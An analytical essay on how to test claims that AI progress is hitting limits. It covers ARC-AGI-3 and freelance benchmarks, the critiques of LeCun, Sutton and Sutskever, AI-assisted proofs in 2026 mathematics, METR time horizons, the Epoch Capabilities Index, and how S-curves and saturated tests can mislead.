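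ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 in the more generous set-up used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. GPT-6 still costs more than human players, however. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. It excluded the 25 public games, so it covered at most 110 games, at $170 or more each. A human player received about $18 for attempting and completing a game.

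The choice of model matters as much as the date. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% on 28 September, and its smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% nine days later. Someone who tested only Haiku could have reported in October that AI can't learn a simple game, when the test had shown this only for Haiku.

As far as outsiders can tell, solving these games took only better models of the same general kind, with better handling of long conversations, and not a change of approach comparable to reasoning models. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

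### Freelance work

Tests of paid work are closer to what most people want to know about. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

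"AI fails at 97.5% of freelance jobs" was a fair summary when the index appeared, but it was badly out of date a year later. The best model still falls short on almost six projects in ten, so a client can't simply hand over the work. Even so, the original score is now almost no evidence of a fundamental obstacle.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in 13 months. The score can't exceed 100%, which leaves room for only one more doubling, so growth at that rate has to end soon even if the models keep improving just as fast. Slower growth in this score next year would therefore not be enough to show that AI progress is slowing.

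### Where progress is slow

Models have improved much less on some other tasks. Corrêa and colleagues tested them on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes into place but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Three successive Gemini models solved 11, 14 and 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and the best specialised program solved 22. Models did best on tasks where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. Sokoban has no simple pattern to repeat, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the plan.

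That is a better lead for a doubter than the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't yet pass the checks. The three models came out within about a year of each other, none is among the latest, and none could use tools. With tools, a model could write a search program or call an existing planner.

Writing is another candidate, because Majumdar reported that benchmark scores for it had stalled. But writing quality is hard to measure. If good judges disagree about which story is better, scores can stop rising even though the stories are improving, or because nobody can say what would count as an improvement.

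To make a strong case, a doubter would need a task that ordinary people do well, with examples that no model has seen. The best current models would have to fail at it even with tools and enough time, and scores would have to stay nearly flat over several generations of models.

### Were the models trained for the test?

Doubters often reply that scores rise because developers train their models for the tests. There is good reason to suspect this. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people did better on a 2025 mathematics contest than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The 2024 problems had been public for longer, so some models had probably seen them in training. Another hint is that GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second version of ARC-AGI but 7.78% on the third. Whatever made it good at the grids in the second version did not carry over to the games in the third.

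A test can help developers raise their scores in several ways. If a model has memorised the answers, its score doesn't measure its ability. If it has practised on similar tasks, it has learned something, though perhaps only for tasks of that kind. People can also build software around a model to suit the test. By the end of July, a month before GPT-6, one agent built this way had solved all the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

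New and disguised tasks help to tell memory from skill. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks but none once the names were removed, as expected of a model that relies on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 with the names and 231 without them. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the disguise, so earlier practice may have helped it there. On the four kinds it never recognised, it still solved 134 tasks, down from 141, which memorised answers can't explain.

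Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it there was for ARC-AGI-3. If developers can train a model to do a task, it is wrong to claim that the current approach could never do it. But a doubter can still maintain that models cope badly with tasks nobody has prepared them for. That weakness would matter a great deal in work where each job is different, or where no one can mark enough practice answers.

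The first scores on a new test are the best evidence on this point, if developers finished the models before the test came out. By that measure, the models of early 2026 were poor at unfamiliar games. GPT-6's score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether this has changed, because OpenAI released the model almost six months after the test came out. A fourth version of ARC-AGI, with tasks unlike those in the first three, would test GPT-6 more fairly.

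## Testing arguments that the current approach lacks something essential

Some doubters accept that models overcome one failure after another, but still think they lack an ability that further training won't give them. Their arguments nearly always take the same form:

1. A goal, usually AGI, requires a certain ability.
2. The current approach can't produce that ability.
3. Nobody can add the ability to the current approach.
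4. So researchers must abandon the approach to reach the goal.

Doubters often leave out step 3, although it usually decides the matter. An outsider can question each step.

The usual evidence that a goal requires an ability is that people use that ability to reach the goal. This evidence is not conclusive, because machines often do a job differently from people. For example, a navigation app plans a route across a city without ever having seen a street.

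Anyone who says that the current approach can't produce an ability should name a task that would reveal it. Yann LeCun gave a clear example on a podcast in January 2022: if someone pushes a table, an object lying on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. He was wrong, because by early 2023 chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

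Whether researchers could add the missing ability depends partly on what counts as an addition. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new kind of network or training procedure. They count learning after release as an evolution, because many researchers are already working on it with the largest models. Models of the world count as an evolution if they emerge inside today's networks, and as a paradigm shift if they need a new design. A practical test is whether developers could add the ability to a model they have already trained, as they did with reinforcement learning. If they can, its absence may delay progress but doesn't end the current approach.

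### LeCun: models of the physical world

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and has since left Meta to found a company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. He gave his reasons in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that does a job without any training. He added that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict.

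LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how an action will change the surroundings. Predicting every pixel of a street scene is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf will move. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image. Ideally the list records that a car is braking but not how the leaves are moving. To plan, the system tries different actions in its model and picks the ones whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

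The main difficulty is that a network can make perfect but useless predictions by giving every image the same list. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a training method that avoids this. The resulting model has only 15 million parameters, about 1/19,000 as many as Gopher. It performed competitively on a range of two- and three-dimensional control tasks and planned up to 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models. These results show that the design works on a small scale, but not that it would keep improving with size as language models have.

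LeCun's argument is strongest for robots and cars, and weaker for law, programming or AI research, where most of the work consists of manipulating symbols. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. The joke is fair if the goal is to match people at everything, but someone who wants to know whether AI will transform office work can ignore driving.

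The comparison with a teenager also leaves out the sixteen or so years of watching the world before the first driving lesson. LeCun makes this early experience part of his case. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to some 10^14 bytes, about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text. But most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, and children born blind learn about the world too, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from them. Developers also already train large models on images and video.

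*From Tokens to States* (2026) disputes that researchers would have to start again. It describes language models as a restricted kind of world model and sets out a series of intermediate designs, each of which could start from the one before. These designs predict several tokens at once or the network's own internal state. The paper concedes that LeCun's final goal is beyond current language models, and that the last step to JEPA would be a break from the earlier designs, because suitable training data is scarce and nobody knows the right architecture.

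In January 2025 LeCun said that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the existing kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. The latest date for his prediction is therefore January 2030. Almost two years after he made it, language models are still central to the leading systems.

### Do errors add up?

LeCun has another argument, which he has used in talks since 2023 and which would apply even to tasks made up entirely of text. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token carries some risk of an error that takes the answer off course. If the risk is e at every step, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is

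(1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that fixing this problem would require a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every error is permanent. Suppose instead that the model, or a program checking its work, notices some of the errors and the model redoes those steps:

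| Share of errors caught | Risk left per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the share of its errors that a model fails to catch lets it manage tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. So task length depends at least as much on how well the model catches errors as on how rarely it makes them.

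Where a program can check every step, models can catch almost all of their errors. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If even one line in 100,000 had been invalid, the proof would have contained 170 invalid lines, and Lean would have rejected it. Models can also recover from much larger failures. In earlier work on the same problem, all 650 of Claude's first ideas failed, but a second round produced a new result about the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis.

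Without such a checker, models catch fewer errors, though nobody has a general figure for how many. Success rates on freelance projects allow a rough guess at how often errors go uncaught. If a project consisted of 1,000 steps that all had to be right, the 2.5% success rate of October 2025 would imply an uncaught error in about one step in 270, and the 41.3% rate of November 2026 would imply one in about 1,100. Real projects don't divide into equal steps like this, and some failures come from a lack of skill rather than slips. Still, LeCun's formula gives no reason to think the rate of uncaught errors has stopped falling. His conclusion would hold only for a model that could neither check nor revise its work.

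### Sutton: learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, thinks AI has been copying people when it should have been learning from its own experience. In a speech in July 2026, he said that methods based on human data had reached their limit and could not generate new knowledge, as 金 (2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He argued that language models have no goal, and that without a reward they can't judge their own behaviour or check whether what they say is true.

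Genewein and colleagues describe a technical problem that supports his argument. Records of other people's decisions may not contain enough information about cause and effect to train a model to make decisions. Suppose that doctors prescribe a drug whenever a test shows an infection, but the records leave out the test. A model trained on these records learns that patients who were given the drug had infections. When the model prescribes the drug itself, it may treat the prescription as evidence of an infection, even though the prescription was only a guess. A model that could act and observe the results would detect the error.

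Sutton's criticism fits pretraining much better than it fits the current approach as a whole, which also includes reinforcement learning and so has a goal and a reward. One of his own examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems by trial and error in Lean. AlphaProof also included a pretrained language model, so it is partly evidence that developers can add learning from experience to the systems they already have.

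Sutton would reply that developers still choose the training problems and that the learning stops before release. He and his former student Khurram Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any AI or simulator, so whatever an AI has learned is only approximate and needs constant updating. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake".

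In Sutton's design, called OaK, an AI sets itself small problems, learns a skill for solving each one, and then plans using those skills. He admits that nobody can build it yet, and says that AGI might take five, ten or even 20 years, according to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. That range fits both a forecast of AGI in 2031 and a forecast of 2046. His new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a small light bulb uses, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

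He also told reporters that in eight years learning from experience would be as widely accepted as language models are today (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). This prediction would be hard to score, because the companies that make language models already use reinforcement learning heavily and could say they accepted learning from experience long ago.

Sutton and LeCun agree that language models are not enough, but they disagree about what is missing. According to 胡, Sutton considers it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics. He wants a model that can answer questions such as "Would I be happy if I took this job?" So their views aren't independent evidence that the same ability is missing. At least one of them may be wrong about what AI needs, and language models might not need what either of them proposes.

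### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better over months by learning how the firm works and which mistakes to avoid. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, however often it does similar work. Many researchers think AI can't replace most employees without continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use without losing earlier skills.

The obvious solution, continuing to train the model while people use it, can make the model lose abilities it already had, because a network stores old and new knowledge in the same parameters. Training it on a firm's accounts changes parameters that its ability to write French or code may depend on. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

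In the podcast episode, Sutton said that forgetting was "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm keeps replacing a few of the network's least useful units with fresh ones. It mainly addresses a related problem, that networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so no one has yet shown how well it would reduce forgetting in a very large language model. But if Sutton is right, continual learning isn't a fundamental obstacle for neural networks.

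Developers can also work around the problem without changing the parameters. A model can write notes, search records of its earlier work or draw on a very long conversation. Genewein and colleagues mention that some people already call this continual learning in a broad sense. GPT-6 learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without changing its parameters, and did much better when the software preserved its hidden reasoning.

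But those games are short, and a job lasts for years. Some skills are also hard to write down, such as an editor's sense of when a joke will offend. Developers can retrain a model every few months on records of its work, but customers may refuse to share those records, and the model would still learn nothing between updates.

A fair test would have a model work with one team for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy given only the written handover a human employee would get. If the experienced model did no better, it would have learned nothing that a document couldn't convey. If it did much better, and kept improving as a person would, it would no longer matter whether the learning took place in its parameters or its notes.

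### Sutskever: poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes an argument that may be the most troubling of these because it accepts that models do very well in tests. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models are dramatically worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He described a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

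Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them heavily on the skills that benchmarks measure. He expected the current approach to go some way further and then stall, although AI companies could still earn enormous revenues. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person would take five to 20 years.

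GPT-5.6 is a good example of what he means, since it did well on the second version of ARC-AGI but poorly on the third. GPT-6's near-perfect score on the third version weakens the argument only a little, because the games came out months before the model.

A better reply is that AI might not need to learn as efficiently as people do. A student who needs 10,000 hours to learn a skill spends years of a short life on it, but an AI company pays for the practice once and can then run as many copies of the trained model as it has chips for. If developers could produce enough practice for every valuable skill, poor generalisation would raise the cost of AI progress without stopping it.

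So the argument depends on how much valuable work can't be practised in advance. Founding a company and responding to a new disease are rare events, and each case is different. Programming, by contrast, offers billions of examples and quick tests. An outsider can test Sutskever's view by tracking the gap between models' scores on familiar tasks and their first scores on tasks published after the models were finished. His view implies that the gap will stay large across generations of models. If it shrinks steadily, developers are improving generalisation within the current approach.

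### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to get beyond human concepts. People formed ideas such as force by observing and experimenting, while a language model gets those ideas ready-made from text. On this view, AI is improving so fast on benchmarks because it is learning what people have already worked out, and its progress may slow when it reaches human level.

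They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person of that time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries, many thousands of researchers and much better instruments. A model that only reads can't make new observations. For a fair comparison, the model would need to be able to request measurements, build on its own earlier results, and work with many copies of itself for a long time.

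Lerchner's deeper argument is that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, and that this takes a being with experiences to connect the symbols to physical reality. This claim is about consciousness as much as AI, and no benchmark can settle it. An outsider can only test its practical consequence, that AI systems won't produce basic new concepts people find useful.

Even if the barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues don't expect it to hold AI at human level. It could limit each individual system while large groups of fast systems went far beyond what people can do. The researchers also suggest that interactive learning might overcome the barrier, which would bring AI closer to what Sutton wants. But a new theory of nature would still need experiments, and a chemical reaction takes the same time whether a person or an AI runs the experiment. So AI might advance no faster than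 laboratory work in fields where it needed new concepts about the physical world.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows about new ideas

Sutton and Lerchner both doubt that models trained on human writing can produce anything really new. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because experts can say whether a result was known before and whether it is correct. In 2026 AI systems, some of them working with mathematicians, settled a series of famous questions:

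| Question | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | May | More pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart than Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 |
| Jacobian conjecture | By July | False in three or more dimensions |
| Navier–Stokes equations | September and November | Fluid flow can "blow up" to infinite speeds, first with an outside force and then without one |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | True |
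| VP versus VNP | November | The two classes of problems are different |

Two months before Sutton's speech in July, an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture. That disproves any claim that no system built on a language model can find new knowledge. If Sutton meant only that imitation alone can't do it, he may still be right, because these models also learned by trial and reward.

The results differ in how much invention they needed. The Jacobian conjecture concerned formulas that turn one point in space into another. According to the conjecture, any such formulas that pass a certain test based on calculus can be undone by similar formulas. Refuting it only required finding formulas that pass the test but send two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example was extremely quick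 to verify but unlikely to have been found by brute force. So the search needed insight, though not necessarily a new concept.

The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, is a harder test. In March, Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). At least the new connection seems to have been found.

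Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, gave an example in the statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point of interest. A polynomial has a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of such points. But counting repeated zeros requires something like differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, an operation from another part of number theory. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000 if X is a million.

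Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were both known, so a sceptic could call this a recombination of human ideas, but so are many celebrated human proofs. Alpöge also described one of the ideas that he and Claude started from as new and shocking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) refers to new ideas in the proof that mathematicians have yet to explain. Explaining them should become easier, because Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

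#### How much did people contribute?

Alpöge guided the work for months. By his account, he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and led Claude to the right analogue of that setting, but Claude far outpaced him near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thinks current AI could not have done it alone.

He may be right about that proof, but other results needed much less help. OpenAI released hundreds of them in October, most from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. An earlier result of Claude's about the zeta function was a by-product of its attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic had asked it to do.

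The ability isn't limited to one model or one gifted partner, either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs, hours apart, that VP and VNP are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The proofs show that no method can efficiently calculate the permanent, a number derived from a square table of other numbers, as the table gets larger. The similar but more famous question of whether P equals NP is still open.

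#### Work that nobody can check this way

These results don't refute doubts about work that can't be reliably checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the Riemann proof in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers went through the steps. Mathematicians now trust such checks enough to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed about the Navier–Stokes papers.

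A model writing a biography or a business strategy has no such check, so it gets less reward to learn from in training and catches fewer of its errors afterwards. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Many kinds of work fall in between. An engineer can test a bridge design in a simulator, and a chemist can try out a proposed molecule, although both checks are slower and less certain than Lean.

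The mathematics also leaves much of the abstraction barrier untested. Mathematicians had already written the questions and the definitions needed to state them, and nobody had to form a concept from observations of nature. A stronger test would be whether AI can introduce a definition that mathematicians adopt because it helps them with problems it was not made for. Mathematicians will need some years to find out, since they have only begun to read the proofs.

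## Testing claims that progress is slowing

A claim that AI progress is slowing is about a rate, so no single success or failure can settle it. The usual evidence is a chart that plots some measure of ability against release date. People have used such charts to argue both that AI will soon overtake humanity and that it has stalled, sometimes from much the same data.

### Reading a capability chart

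Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on a chart's vertical scale. Suppose the longest task that AI can manage grows from 4 hours to 8, then 16, then 28 in successive years. The yearly gain rises from 4 hours to 8 and then 12, so the line bends upwards on an ordinary scale. But the task length doubles in each of the first two years and grows by only 75% in the third, so the line bends downwards on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Anyone who says that progress is slowing therefore has to say whether they mean the yearly gain in hours or the percentage growth.

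Trend lines can also mislead. METR's assessment of Anthropic charted the company's models on METR's ability index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw the chart without trend lines, with public models only, and with different choices of model. dprkay interpreted the data as a jump when Anthropic built Mythos, its largest kind of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's own estimate was 1.9 times. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a jump and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. If someone mistakes a jump for a new trend, they will see a later return to the old pace as a slowdown.

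### Time horizons

The best-known chart shows METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works out the figure for each model:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
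4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.86, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as h.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

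In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares how quickly the horizon doubled under the two sets:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old scores for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has doubled about every seven months over the whole period, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold in a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing 17-fold.

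The revision also shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

Some stretches of the scale are also easier to climb than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of an hour. Models thus crossed much of the easy stretch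 just when growth seemed to speed up.

The easy stretch can't explain everything, though. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That rise is entirely above the easy stretch, and it amounts to a doubling every 3.7 months. This is a rough check because it uses only two models and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes.

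Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and other uncertainties, and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. He could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, that would distort the times for long tasks more than short ones and so could change the trend.

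#### The top of the range

METR's biggest problem in 2026 was that models had become too capable for its tasks to measure reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, but warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

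With so much uncertainty, a few flat measurements at the top of the chart would be weak evidence that progress had slowed. METR responded with harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

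The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, gave a clear reason to doubt that this trend would last. It put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on computing. A company can multiply a small budget many times over but can't do the same with a large one. The post predicted a slowdown but not an obstacle, and still gave a median of three years until AGI.

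### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can be unrepresentative or too easy, so Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. In this method, a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. New benchmarks can replace old ones that become too easy. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

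Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

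The best public models then improved at a steady pace through mid-2026. Epoch AI's published scores show the record rising from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The increase was 14.8 points a year in the first period and 14.9 in the second. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled doesn't contradict this, because it concerned one company and included unreleased models.

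Over shorter periods the index is too noisy to show much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in July 2026, scored about a point below Fable 5. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because six weeks of normal progress adds less than two points and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

The index's straight-line rise is compatible with the exponential rise in METR's horizons. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the index rose by 21 points and the horizon doubled about five times, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four points. This relationship is loose, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same index score, but METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214.

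### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Exponential growth can't last forever, and sceptics often say that AI is really on an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. If E is the exponential, C the ceiling and L the logistic curve with the same early growth, then

L = E / (1 + E/C), and therefore 1 − L/E = L/C

The second equation means that the logistic curve lies below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is only 10% lower. This is what happens if the time horizon doubles every four months at first:

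| Share of ceiling reached | Months since it was at 1% | Where the exponential would be | Doubling time at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.01% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 13.8 | 11% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 20.2 | 33% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 26.5 | 100% | 8 months |
| 90% | 39.2 | 900% | 40 months |

Going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% takes 12.7 months, while the exponential would take 9.3 months. An observer who knew the early doubling time exactly would see a delay of less than three and a half months by the halfway point.

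Real measurements are too imprecise to reveal a ceiling this early. If horizons can never exceed 120 hours, or three working weeks, a model at 12 hours has reached 10% of the ceiling, and without a ceiling it would be at 13.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 did score 12 hours, but METR's interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both values. The early slowdown in the table is also smaller than the change METR caused by revising its tasks.

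METR doesn't fit logistic curves to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and tiny changes in the early measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling. But the same calculation shows that there would be hardly any sign of a slowdown two years before the curve went flat, so the lack of one is weak evidence that progress will continue. Evidence about where a ceiling lies has to come from elsewhere, such as the supply of chips or a task that models persistently fail.

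### Tests that run out of room

Some curves flatten because the test has a maximum score. If a model gets 40% of the questions on an exam wrong and its successors halve the number of errors every year, the scores are 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The yearly gain falls from 20 points to 2.5, which looks as if progress is stalling, although the error rate still halves each year.

The late gains can also matter more than the early ones. If a job consists of ten such questions and every answer must be right, a model that scores 90% completes it 35% of the time, and one that scores 97.5% completes it 78% of the time.

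A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, and saturation hides differences between models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores up to March 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The five best programming models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but differed by up to 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

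#### The "scaling wall" paper

A saturated test can make AI progress appear to be nearing a limit. For example, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025) plots models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against the computing power used to train them. The curve flattens towards 95%. At 10^25 operations, ten times more computing power adds about 12 points. At 10^26 it adds about three, and beyond 10^27 less than one. Shukla concludes that scale alone won't lead to AGI and that "the mathematics proves" there is a wall.

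Any curve of these scores has to flatten as it nears 100%. Shukla also chose an S-shaped curve, so his graph would show a ceiling whether or not the data did. He anchored it to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. He argues that other types of curve support his result because they gave similar results at the top end, but the ones he names are all S-shaped too.

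He uses a score of 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI, which undermines his conclusion. His own figures have a model reaching 90% at about 10^25 operations, the amount he assumes for Claude 4.1, so by that definition scaling had already produced AGI. He would presumably say that Claude 4.1 wasn't AGI, and he'd be right, but then the flattening of MMLU-Pro scores is weak evidence about how far away AGI is.

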